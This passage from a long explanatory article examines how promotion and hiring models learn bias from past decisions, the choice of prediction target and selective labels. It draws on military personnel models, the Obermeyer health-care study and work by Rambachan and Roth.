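The military intelligence error was arbitrary, because the phrases that lowered the scores had nothing to do with ability to command. Branch is also not a protected trait. A model can learn many patterns like this, including a preference for a rater's favourite adjective or for people who once worked at a particular office. These patterns are unfair to the individuals who lose out, but they do not change the mix of men and women selected if both groups have the relevant feature equally often.

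They do change it if one group has the feature more often. In a score that is a simple sum, like the freight company's, feature *j* adds the following amount to the average gap between men and women:

$$\beta_j\,\big(\bar{x}_{j,\text{men}}-\bar{x}_{j,\text{women}}\big)$$

Here *β<sub>j</sub>* is the feature's coefficient, and the two terms in brackets are the feature's averages for men and women. The freight company's model subtracts 0.01 for each month of part-time work. If everyone who has worked part-time did so for twelve months, as Dana Ruiz did, the average is 0.6 months for men and 4.5 for women. The feature then puts women 0.039 behind men on average. If men and women had worked part-time equally often, the penalty would not have added to the gap.

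The same arithmetic applies when a model penalises a branch. Suppose a model marks down certain phrases, and 30 invitations that would have gone to one branch go to officers in other branches instead. If one officer in ten is a woman everywhere, women lose three invitations and gain three. With the same model and the same error, if women are 40% of the strong candidates in the penalised branch and 10% elsewhere, they lose twelve and gain three.

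DefenseScoop notes that women and minorities have historically been less well represented in the US Army's combat positions, from which senior officers traditionally came. Col. Kristin Saling, who directed the team behind AutoCSL, said that women and minorities had lower strength of file scores than white men, but that the white men were in armour, infantry and "some of the kind of high-prestige command positions". Her team did not yet know how much of the difference came from branch and wanted to study it. Without such a study, nobody can say whether a model that copies those scores passes on a difference in experience, a preference for certain branches or a bias against certain people.

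### Models that predict promotion itself

Some military models are trained to predict promotion. The Navy asked the Institute for Defense Analyses to find out which features predict who stays in the service and who reaches commander, the first rank that requires a highly selective board. In *Explaining Differences in Predicted O-5 Promotion Outcomes by Race/Ethnicity and Sex*, Lockwood, King and Augustine (2020) trained models on the records of 45,006 officers in combat command specialties. No officer's promotion depended on this research.

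The researchers gave the models 306 features but left out race, ethnicity and sex. They acknowledged that other features might act as proxies. One candidate is an officer's subspecialty, a secondary professional field that usually requires a master's degree, which was the strongest predictor of promotion for every demographic group. When the researchers sorted subspecialties into 23 categories, white men made up almost all the officers in about half of them. If a model adds points for one of those categories, almost all the officers who benefit are white men.

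Which group a subspecialty helped more depended on the field. Some of the mixed fields, including regional security studies and information sciences, raised the predicted chances of women and minority officers more than those of white men. Nuclear engineering and systems engineering did the reverse. A feature's importance in a model therefore does not reliably show which group it helps, so a developer has to check the direction of its effect and which people have the feature.

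Religion, family and citizenship origin had little visible influence on predicted promotion, but the postal code of an officer's unit was among the important features. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that the postal code may have stood in for some of those traits.

The researchers estimated each feature's contribution with SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the features behind it. A subspecialty in oceanography multiplied Black men's odds of promotion by 1.96 on average and white men's by 1.72. Odds are the chance of promotion divided by the chance of no promotion, so multiplying them by 1.96 raises a 30% chance to about 46%. The paper instead multiplies the 30% itself by 1.96 and reports 59%. The figures are also correlations, so an officer would not necessarily gain as much by taking up oceanography. The researchers wanted to describe the records, so they held none back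 to test how well the model would predict new cases.

Among Navy officers who joined between 2001 and 2004, 22% of men and 14% of women reached commander. Among those who served at least 14 years, 70% of men and 84% of women did. Women were scarce among commanders mainly because more of them had left the Navy. If a developer labeled every recruit by whether they reached commander, the labels would train a model to predict who leaves as well as whom promotion boards reject. Lockwood and colleagues avoided this by modeling staying and promotion separately.

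RAND, a US research organisation, built a model for the Air Force that is closer to practical use. Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System* (PReSS), used the text of officers' performance reports to predict promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores of a board that chooses officers for further education. PReSS records which terms appear in each report and fits a model of the past decisions. This works well because Air Force reports use such restricted language. Simple linear models, which add or subtract points for each term, predicted about as accurately as deep learning, the more elaborate method behind modern AI, and people can see directly how many points each term adds or subtracts.

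In *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System for Air Force Active-Duty Officers*, Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025) extended PReSS to senior enlisted personnel. The best version combines the text of reports with administrative data, and they recommend that the Air Force put it into operation. They also suggest giving personnel automated feedback. They describe the system as an "objective benchmark" against which to compare the decisions of raters and development teams.

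Calling PReSS "objective" overstates the case, because its labels are earlier decisions by the same institution. It applies one rule to everybody, and comparing a decision with the usual pattern is a good way to find odd cases. But if boards have consistently undervalued some kinds of career, the model will undervalue them too, and a board that began to correct the mistake would appear to be in error. David Schulker, who worked on RAND's Air Force models, told Federal News Network that the researchers wanted a model that would score an officer's record the same way a human judge would.

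### Trials on promotion boards

The Army has since started to bring a model into promotion boards for enlisted soldiers, which neither AutoCSL nor the Navy study did. In autumn 2025 it announced a pilot for the boards that promote non-commissioned officers, such as sergeants. These boards review thousands of records and must rank every soldier, including those with no realistic chance of promotion. The Army wants software to remove the uncompetitive records first.

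The pilot combines two tasks that carry different risks. The first is to check whether a soldier has the required schooling and experience. The Army sets these prerequisites openly, so a computer can check them without learning from past boards, although the prerequisites themselves may favour some groups. The second is to score soldiers' evaluation reports, for which the Army has developed its own algorithm, and that algorithm can pick up any pattern in past scoring.

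Col. Tom Malejko, the data scientist who led the work on AutoCSL, said at the annual conference of the Association of the U.S. Army that the developers had added controls against bias. According to Task & Purpose, the system does not use branch, rank, or the racial or ethnic character of a soldier's name, because, in Malejko's words, some of these "may correlate with different scores". This is a sensible precaution after the earlier error with military intelligence reports, but it removes only the direct signal. The vocabulary of each branch, which caused that error, remains in the text. Malejko also said the Army would need further authority from Congress before using such a system on officer promotion boards.

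The Air Force is at an earlier stage. Chief Master Sgt. David Wolfe, its most senior enlisted member, said in May 2026 that the service was running experiments based on how it had conducted promotion boards and chosen people for awards in the past, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* reports. In Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026), Wolfe names screening and ranking for promotion boards as new uses of AI, but says the service is "not letting AI pick" officers. The software would prepare the material to make it easier for a human to judge. Wolfe did not say what the experimental models predict.

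Both services stress that people make the final decision, and in the Army people can override the software at every step. How much protection this gives depends on what the software does before people see the files. The board still considers every candidate if the software highlights parts of a file, but software that screens candidates out in effect decides their cases unless someone reviews the rejected files. The Army is adopting screening so that its boards don't have to review those files.

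### The case for copying

Copying past decisions has advantages, and speed is the easiest to demonstrate. According to the Army's own announcement on DVIDS, a military news service, producing command invitations usually takes six to eight weeks, including a board's review and a general's approval. With AutoCSL, the command ran the model on a Thursday night and had an approved list by about 2 p.m. on Friday. Malejko argues that senior officers can then spend their time on the strongest candidates, at the stage where careful judgement matters most.

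Consistency is a better argument for using the model than speed. The Army's developers examined cases in which the model and a human reviewer disagreed widely, and found that in some the reviewer had missed something or been unusually harsh. Saling thought the model's score was much fairer in several of these. There is good statistical reason to expect this, because a model fitted to many thousands of scores averages out differences in how strict reviewers are. This works if files reach reviewers more or less at random, so that a reviewer's strictness is unrelated to what the files contain.

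Averaging reviewers' decisions does not remove a preference they share. If most of them score infantry careers above intelligence careers, the model will too, and more consistently than any individual reviewer. Whether that consistency is an improvement depends on how much of the old unfairness came from individual whim and how much from common opinion, which an employer is unlikely to know without checking.

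A model is easier to check than a board. Malejko's team chose a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, partly because they could see why it had given a particular score. Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, argue for a similar reason that the department should consider machine learning as an aid in personnel decisions. They accept that algorithms can introduce bias but do not think human-only decisions are preferable, because people can audit an algorithm and constrain it to meet a stated goal of fairness. *Deep Neural Networks* (2023), an article on automating part of the selection of squadron leaders in Air Force special operations, adds that such a process could alert commanders to systematic disadvantages for particular groups. The article treats the model partly as a way to study past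 decisions, and a model trained to copy those decisions is well suited to this.

Being able to inspect what the model learned is probably the strongest point in favour of copying, but an inspection can reassure people too easily. Schulker and colleagues found that the terms PReSS relied on matched statements that expert raters would recognise as important. That is good evidence that the model had learned the experts' standards, but not that those standards predict who will do well at the next rank. A phrase that looks reasonable to an expert may also be more common in reports on men. Checking for these problems requires comparing how often the phrase appears for each group and what happened to the officers afterwards.

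RAND's researchers also suggest uses that give a model less power. PReSS can summarise the most significant statements and detractors in a record without recommending a decision. In *Leveraging Machine Learning to Improve Human Resource Management*, Schulker, Walsh and colleagues (2024) advise the Air Force to prioritise such summaries, to test systems for accuracy, fairness and explainability, and to give those systems a larger role only gradually. A summary can still influence a reader by leaving out an achievement that earlier boards ignored, but the reader can check the full record.

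Automation may also weaken the evidence needed for later checks. Malejko planned to retrain AutoCSL on the latest evaluations to keep it current with new units and terms. Retraining requires human scores, and an organisation that stops scoring files by hand will have fewer recent ones. If it uses the model's own scores instead, the next version will learn to repeat the previous version's mistakes.

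The invented company shows how consistency can do harm. Its managers were inconsistent because they passed over 160 ready line staff while promoting 80 people from support, where they thought candidates were less suitable on the whole. The model removed that inconsistency, and with it the only route to promotion for 56 of the 128 women the managers had promoted.

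## How the choice of target changes who is selected

A company that does not want its model to copy old promotion decisions can train it to predict something else. Employee files don't directly record who the best employees are, so someone has to choose a substitute that the company does record, such as sales or days of absence. Each substitute covers only part of what the company wants.

Personnel psychologists call this the criterion problem. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains why it is hard to solve. Researchers can check a hiring test against later job performance, but they generally have no higher standard for checking a measure of job performance. Even people who do the same job find it hard to agree on what good work is. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) lists motivation, fit with the job or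 organisation, and expected length of service as possible meanings of a "good" hire.

These are the targets that employers are most likely to have on file:

| Target | What it leaves out | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | People who were ready but had no vacancy, did not apply or were passed over | Groups that managers put forward or chose less often |
| Supervisor's rating | Work the supervisor did not see or does not value | Groups that supervisors underrate, as with the retail chain's ratings of potential |
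| Sales | The quality of the territory, help given to colleagues, whether customers come back | People with poorer territories or fewer hours |
| Tenure (length of service) | How well the person worked and why they left | Groups that left sooner, including because of bad treatment |
| Absence or lateness | The quality of the work and the reason for the absence | People with disabilities, caring duties or long journeys to work |

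Even a seemingly harmless target such as punctuality can put a group at a disadvantage. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from the workplace, they may be late more often, however well they work.

### A health-care model that predicted costs

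The best-known study of target choice, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), is about patients. US health systems use prediction models to decide which people with complex health needs to enrol in programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The study examined one of the most widely used of these models. Its developers had left out race. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and because sicker patients usually cost more, they trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs.

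Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The model predicted costs accurately, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicting cost understated how ill they were. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and lower trust in doctors. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score, the Black share of patients above the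 threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
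| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The middle columns give the share of each outcome that the top 3% accounted for. Every model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others, and the largest difference in any of these columns is 4.4 percentage points. Comparing the models only by how well they predicted would therefore have shown little difference between them, even though the share of Black patients nearly doubled from one model to another.

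Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that hiring models have similar flaws because they learn from employment decisions and supervisors' ratings. Employers will find this harder to fix. The hospital could use diagnoses and blood tests, but an employer seldom has a measure of merit that is as independent of the people who made the earlier decisions.

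### Searching across several targets

Anyone who combines several measures into one target must decide how much weight to give each. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to calculate how much those weights affect who is selected. Earlier research on multiplicity, in which several models perform about equally well but select different people, had mostly compared models that predict the same target. The paper extends the idea to the choice of target.

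Their method starts with several targets that an organisation could reasonably defend. The developers train one model for each target and put the predictions on a common scale. They then add up each person's predictions, using weights that sum to one:

$$s_i(\alpha)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\hat{y}_i^{(j)},\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j=1$$

Here *m* is the number of targets, *ŷ<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>* is the prediction for person *i* on target *j*, *α<sub>j</sub>* is that target's weight and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the person's final score. Using a single target is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The organisation selects the *k* people with the highest scores. Let *T<sub>i</sub>(α)* be 1 if person *i* is among them and 0 otherwise. For a group *g* with *n<sub>g</sub>* members, the selection rate is

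$$r_g(\alpha)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}T_i(\alpha)$$

An optimisation program then searches the permitted weights for those that produce the lowest and highest values of this rate. The gap between these values measures how much of a group's success depends on the weights.

Suppose a company has three sales jobs and eight applicants, four men and four women. One model predicts their first-year sales and another predicts how customers will rate them, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

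| Applicant | Predicted sales | Predicted customer rating | Score with equal weights | Selected using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 90 | 20 | 55 | Sales |
| Luis | 80 | 40 | 60 | Sales |
| Karl | 30 | 90 | 60 | Customer rating |
| Omar | 40 | 50 | 45 | None of these |
| Ruth | 75 | 70 | 72.5 | Sales; equal weights |
| Ines | 65 | 75 | 70 | Customer rating; equal weights |
| Mei | 60 | 80 | 70 | Customer rating; equal weights |
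| Joan | 20 | 30 | 25 | None of these |

With sales alone, the company selects one of the four women, a rate of 25%. With customer ratings alone it selects two, and with equal weights it selects three. Across all possible weights, it never selects fewer than one or more than three. It selects one when sales have a weight above 0.70 and three when the weight is between about 0.31 and 0.67. The mixture favours women more than either target alone because three of the women do well on both measures, while the strongest men do well on only one. Watson-Daniels and colleagues produced the same effect with partly artificial data. One target favoured the young and the other the old, and a mixture selected more people from a group concentrated in middle age.

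The weights that give women their highest selection rate leave no places for men, so maximizing one group's rate is not necessarily fair. The search finds the range of attainable rates, but the company still has to justify the rate it chooses within that range.

Omar and Joan miss out whatever weights the company chooses, but the other six applicants each get a job under some weights and not under others. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call the share of applicants whose outcome depends on the weights the multi-target ambiguity, which is 75% here.

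Their own results come from health care. They used the public version of the hospital data, which imitates the real records to protect patients' privacy, with the same three targets and the same cut-off at the top 3%. In most comparisons, models differed by less than 5 percentage points in the share of each outcome that the selected patients accounted for, but the share of selected patients who were Black differed by more than 10 points. The weights that selected the most Black patients were 0.05 for total costs, 0 for avoidable costs and 0.95 for chronic conditions. Because chronic conditions had nearly all the weight, most of the change must come from predicting illness instead of cost, and very little from combining the targets.

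In a smaller version of the data, the multi-target ambiguity was nearly 5%. When the researchers kept one target and varied only the model, allowing slightly less accurate ones, the figure was between about 1% and 2%. The comparison is rough because the formulas they cite divide by different totals, all patients in one case and selected patients in the other. The numbers for hiring could also be different. Cost and illness tend to rise together, but an employer's targets may be less closely related, in which case the choice of weights could affect more of the selections.

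### Weighting the parts of job performance

Personnel psychologists were studying the same problem in employment decades earlier. They often divide job performance into task performance, which is how well people do their core duties, and contextual performance, which includes helping colleagues and taking on extra work. According to *Task Performance and Contextual Performance* (1997), supervisors give the two roughly equal weight when they judge someone's overall performance.

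The gap between groups depends on which measure an employer uses. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) combined 97 studies of Black and white employees in the United States. It expressed each gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individuals vary. The last column below converts each gap into a selection ratio. This conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that an employer ranks people on the measure itself and selects enough of them to include the top 10% of white employees.

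| Measure | Average gap in favour of white employees | Implied selection ratio for Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| Job knowledge test | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Overall performance | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Task performance | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Promotion | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Salary | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Contextual performance | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Absence and lateness | 0.09 | 0.85 |

A model's predictions would only approximate these measures, so its selection ratio could be higher or lower. The promotion and salary figures come from seven and five samples respectively, many of the studies are very old, and the gaps varied a good deal between workplaces. Even so, an employer could move from far below the four-fifths guideline to just above it by changing what it counts as good performance.

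The gap in overall performance is larger than the gaps in task and contextual performance would predict. If supervisors weight the two equally, and the correlation between them is about 0.5, gaps of 0.21 and 0.13 should combine to roughly 0.20. The recorded gap is 0.35, or 0.28 without one large government data set. Bias in supervisors' general impressions could explain the excess, but so could differences in the jobs studied or in how reliably each study measured performance.

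The choice of target also changes how much weight a model gives to each kind of applicant data. Tests of reasoning mostly predict task performance, while personality questionnaires are better suited to predicting contextual performance. In research cited by McKay and McDaniel, Black employees scored on average 0.90 standard deviations lower than white employees on the tests, while differences on personality measures were negligible. Suppose the questionnaire shows no gap and is uncorrelated with the test. A score that is 80% test and 20% questionnaire then has a gap of 0.87 standard deviations, and one that is 30% test and 70% questionnaire has a gap of 0.35. If a company gives contextual performance more weight in its target, its model will rely more on the questionnaire and the racial gap in scores will shrink, even though nobody has adjusted the model for race.

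Hattrup and colleagues (1997), in *The Effects of Varying Conceptualizations of Job-Performance*, simulated this process using estimates from earlier research. They varied the weights on task and contextual performance and measured how this changed the predictor weights, the percentage of minority applicants hired and the expected performance of those hired. Some approaches both raised total expected performance and reduced the disadvantage to minority applicants. That result depends on accepting a broader idea of performance, because an employer that cares only about task performance would see the same change as a loss.

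Universities face a similar choice. *Criterion-Based Approach to Reducing Adverse Impact in College Admissions* used data on 836 students at 10 US universities and found that the mix of ethnic groups admitted would change meaningfully if universities considered more than test scores and aimed to predict more than first-year grades.

An employer could instead keep its target and adjust the model's predictions to narrow the gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* that such adjustments almost always create predictive bias, meaning that people with the same score perform differently on average depending on their group. The adjustments can also harm strong minority candidates whose files resemble those of the majority, because the adjusted model in effect predicts each candidate's group. Zhang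 and colleagues conclude that machine learning is unlikely to remove gaps in selection rates, though it may bring small improvements.

They measure fairness against the recorded outcome, so the strength of their argument depends on how good a target that outcome is. The hospital's model predicted cost with almost no bias. An employer should therefore examine the target before deciding whether to adjust the predictions.

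### Targets and the managers who make the final choice

A screener's target also affects what happens after screening. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, compare four ways to train a screener whose shortlist goes to a hiring manager. It can learn from past screening decisions, from hiring managers' assessments, from later job performance, or from a combination that predicts performance while resembling the managers less. They say employers, lacking performance data, typically use past screening decisions.

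Some companies put equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply and the screener picks the top 10 of each. The shortlist contains the best seventh of the men and the best third of the women, so the women's screening scores are lower on average. If the manager judges by the same criteria as the screener, most of the jobs will go to men, even if the manager is not biased. If the manager's criteria are unrelated to the screener's, men and women on the shortlist have equal chances. Training a screener to agree with managers therefore undoes much of the effect of a balanced shortlist.

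Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict screening decisions and another to predict managers' decisions at the first interview. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical rankings. The researchers then simulated gender-balanced shortlists for jobs with fewer female than male applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the first interview. In engineering and technical jobs, women made up 36% of those who passed.

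Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend screeners that select good candidates whom managers would probably overlook. In theory this improves the quality of hires, since two different assessments of an applicant contain more information than the same assessment twice. In their simulations it brought in more women with little loss of quality. But the companies' records end at the job offer, so they could not test whether a screener trained on job performance would have chosen better employees or a different mix of employees.

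### Whether measured results are fairer than decisions

One argument for predicting measured results instead of human decisions is that a measure such as a sales figure does not depend on who reads it. Human judgements can vary with the person judging. In an older review that McKay and McDaniel describe, white raters gave white employees higher ratings on average, and Black raters gave Black employees higher ratings.

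How much a person sells depends partly on their territory. Suppose an average salesperson brings in $1.2 million a year in a strong territory and $0.8 million in a weak one, and a company labels everyone who sells at least $1 million as a success. Someone with a weak territory has to be 25% better than average to qualify, while someone with a strong territory can be 17% worse than average and still qualify. If managers give strong territories to 60% of the men and 40% of the women, men will sell about 8% more on average even if both groups are equally skilled. A model trained on those labels will favour applicants who resemble the people with strong territories.

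The company can partly correct for this by dividing each person's sales by what an average salesperson would sell in the same territory. The retail chain's hourly sales goals served a similar purpose, which is one reason to trust the finding that women there outsold men. The adjustment works only if the company knows how much an average salesperson would sell in each territory. It also cannot make up for skills or client relationships that people never had the chance to build.

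Tenure is harder to adjust because an employee who left after fourteen months for a better job gets the same label as one who left after fourteen months of harassment, and exit records may not distinguish them. A short stay is also weak evidence about ability. In the Navy records that Lockwood and colleagues studied, a model trained on length of service would score women lower, while one trained on promotion among those who stayed might score them higher.

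The evidence does not show that racial gaps are reliably smaller in objective measures than in ratings. In McKay and McDaniel's data, the average gap was 0.28 for ratings and 0.22 for objective measures, but without the large government data set, which consists almost entirely of ratings, both were 0.21. Earlier reviews disagreed. One found a gap of 0.30 for ratings and 0.12 for objective measures, while another found a gap of 0.55 for tests of job knowledge and 0.15 for ratings of it.

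The size of a gap does not show whether a measure is fair. McKay and McDaniel deliberately kept studies in which Black and white employees had different opportunities to perform, such as police officers assigned to areas with different crime rates. They argue that unequal opportunity does not in itself make ratings biased. That is right if the purpose is to describe what officers did, but even a perfectly accurate count can mislead an employer trying to predict who would do well in the next job. Medical costs were also misleading, even though insurers recorded them to the dollar.

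### Justifying a target

Some targets are still better than others. Obermeyer and colleagues had a reason to prefer illness to total cost, regardless of the racial mix each target produced. Care programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on some other kinds of care. A patient's number of chronic conditions is therefore closer to the programme's purpose than their total bill. Watson-Daniels and colleagues intend their method for cases where no target is clearly better, so an employer should rule out poor targets before using it.

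Ruling out poor weights can make selection much less arbitrary. In the sales job example, the company may not know whether to give sales a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but it doesn't need to, because Ruth, Ines and Mei get the jobs at every weight in between. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10% of patients in the health data, more than half of those selected were the same whatever the weights. An organisation can be fairly confident about people who are selected at every weight and spend its time on the rest.

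A company can defend its weights by pointing to the job if it chose them before seeing who would be selected. If it runs the search first and then picks the weights that produce the mix it wanted, its reasons will look like excuses, and it could use the same freedom to keep a group out. Weights can also be challenged in court, as those for a fire department's promotion exam were in New Haven, Connecticut. An employer that buys its screening tool may not know which target the vendor chose.

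For the freight company, this approach rules out some convenient targets, such as shipping costs. Dana Ruiz's low costs are good evidence that she can plan routes, but the company is looking for team managers. A better target would be a team's performance under its new manager, including whether its members stay, adjusted for how the team was doing before. The company could calculate this for the colleague who became a manager in 2024, but not for Ruiz, because it has never given her a team.

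## When outcomes are known only for people who were selected

Every employer has the same problem the freight company had with Dana Ruiz. An employer's files record how the people it chose turned out, but not how the people it passed over would have done. Computer scientists call these recorded outcomes selective labels because they exist only for people who got through an earlier decision.

Outcomes are often known for only a small fraction of applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses the records of nearly 49,000 people who applied to a Fortune 500 firm in 2016 and 2017, only 296 of whom had a job performance rating. New systems are hard to evaluate because the data for judging them come from the same decisions they are meant to improve, as D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

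Developers can limit the training data to people whose outcomes are known. They can instead train the model to predict the earlier selection decision, which employers know for everyone. Parasurama and Ipeirotis give the example of LinkedIn Recruiter, whose recommendation algorithm learns from recruiters' decisions because it has no data on how candidates perform in the job. Developers can also keep everyone in the data and count those who were not selected as failures. The choice among these methods can determine which group the model favours.

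### How a higher bar can raise a group's scores

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that training a model on biased decisions can reverse the bias, contrary to the common warning that the model will reproduce it. The paper's main example is police searches, but it extends the argument to hiring.

A manager estimates each applicant's chance of doing well in the job. The estimate draws on the applicant's file and on things that never reach the file, such as how the applicant comes across in an interview. The manager hires everyone whose chance clears a bar, but sets the bar higher for one group:

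$$\text{hire if}\quad E[\,Y\mid X,U,R\,]\;\ge\; c+\tau R$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the person would do well and 0 otherwise, *X* is the recorded information, and *U* is the unrecorded information. *R* is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The ordinary bar is *c*, and *τ* is the extra amount the manager demands from the disadvantaged group.

Members of that group now need better unrecorded qualities to get in, so those who do are stronger on average than their files suggest. Developers then train a model on how well the hired people performed. The model has each person's file and group but nothing from the interview, so it attributes the extra strength to the group. For group members with file *x*, it predicts

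$$E[\,Y\mid x,\ R=1,\ \text{hired}\,]=\mu_x+E[\,U^*\mid U^*\ge c+\tau-\mu_x\,]$$

where *μ<sub>x</sub>* is the true average chance for group members with that file and *U\** is the amount by which the unrecorded information raises or lowers one person's chance. A larger *τ* removes the people with the lowest *U\** from among those hired. The average of those who remain can only rise or stay the same, and so can the model's prediction.

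Suppose 100 men and 100 women with identical résumés apply for sales jobs. Managers interview each applicant and form an impression but do not write it down. They hire men with at least a 50% chance of success and women with at least a 70% chance.

| Impression at interview | Men | Women | Chance of success | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 40 | 80% | 40 | 40 |
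| Fair | 40 | 40 | 50% | 40 | 0 |
| Weak | 20 | 20 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 80 men hired, 52 succeed, which is 65%. Of the 40 women hired, 32 succeed, which is 80%. A model that receives only the résumé and the applicant's sex would give these scores, depending on its target:

| Target | Men | Women | Women, if managers had used the men's bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, among people hired | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
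| Hired or not, among all applicants | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Success, with everyone not hired counted as a failure | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

With top-k selection, a model trained on success among people hired ranks every woman above every man, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. A model trained on either of the other targets repeats the managers' preference and ranks every man above every woman.

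A model that shows bias reversal is still inaccurate. In both groups, 56% would have succeeded, so both scores are too high, the women's (0.80) by more than the men's (0.65). The effect also works against groups that managers favour. If the managers had hired all 100 women, the women's score would be 0.56, and the model would rank them below the men. A company that had made a special effort to hire women could therefore end up with a model that scores them lower than men.

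Rambachan and Roth tested the mechanism on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the unrecorded information, then deleted some searches to imitate police with different degrees of bias, meaning a lower bar for searching African Americans. As this bias grew, a model trained on what the searches found placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two targets placed more there. The researchers created the bias themselves, so the simulation is evidence that the effect can be large with realistic data, but not that real officers or managers behave this way.

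### Where the reversal breaks down

The argument assumes that the label measures performance without bias. If supervisors in the sales example fail to recognise a quarter of the women's successes, the women's recorded success rate drops from 80% to 60%, below the men's 65%, and the model favours men. The reversal disappears once supervisors overlook about 19% of the women's successes. This is a serious weakness, because managers who demand more of women at hiring may well demand more of them in appraisals too. At the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, managers underrated women's potential but apparently not their performance, so a reversal is conceivable there.

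Managers must also know something useful that the model does not. If their interview impressions were worthless, the 40 women they hired would be no better than the other 60, and the higher bar would only reduce the number of women in the data. Having fewer records is a problem in itself. Rambachan and Roth assume unlimited data, but a real company may have hired three women with a particular background, or none, so the model can learn little or nothing about women with that background.

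The result also depends on the form of the bias. In Rambachan and Roth's analysis, managers judge everyone's prospects correctly, or with random errors that meet certain conditions, but hold one group to a higher standard. Managers might instead be worse at judging that group. If they judged men well but chose 40 women more or less at random, about 56% of those women would succeed, compared with 65% of the men, and the model would score women lower. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are less precise for some groups, may lead to different results.

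Most employers also leave sex and race out of their models. In the sales example, a model without a column for sex would give everyone with this résumé a score of 0.70, because 84 of the 120 people hired succeeded. When résumés vary more, the result depends on which applicants have similar ones. If sex can be inferred from proxies in the résumés, the reversal remains. But if the women excluded by the higher bar have résumés more typical of men, their exclusion raises the average success among people hired with that kind of résumé. Most of those people are men, so the higher bar for women can help men.

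### Which target earns the firm more

Both kinds of model make mistakes when the earlier managers were prejudiced. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, asks which mistakes cost a firm more. Jin compares a model trained on the performance of people who were hired with one trained to copy the hiring decision, and considers only applicants from the disadvantaged group.

The firm gains *v<sub>q</sub>* from each qualified person it hires and loses *v<sub>u</sub>* on each unqualified one. It treats the model's score *s* as the true chance that someone is qualified, so it hires when

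$$s\,v_q-(1-s)\,v_u>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s>\frac{v_u}{v_q+v_u}$$

Jin's simulations use a gain of 5 and a loss of 6, which puts the cut-off at about 0.55. The more prejudiced the earlier managers were, the more the performance model overstates applicants' chances, so the firm hires more unqualified people and its profit falls. The copying model's profit first rises with prejudice and then falls, because copying works badly if the managers accepted nearly everyone or nearly no one. The performance model is more profitable than the copying model until prejudice reaches a certain level, and less profitable beyond it.

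This result is a weak business case for copying very prejudiced managers, because the copying model does better only by rejecting applicants from the group. At the extreme, the performance model gives every applicant from the group a score close to 1, so the firm hires them all. Half are qualified in the simulations, so the firm loses an average of 0.5 per applicant. The copying model gives them all a score close to 0, so the firm hires none of them and breaks even. A firm that understood how the earlier managers had chosen people would not trust either score without question.

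The result holds only if hiring every applicant would lose money on average. It also depends on a technical assumption about the people only the performance model would accept. Jin finds this assumption natural but does not prove it in general. The model leaves out other applicants, so it cannot show what would happen when the two groups compete for a fixed number of places at a firm.

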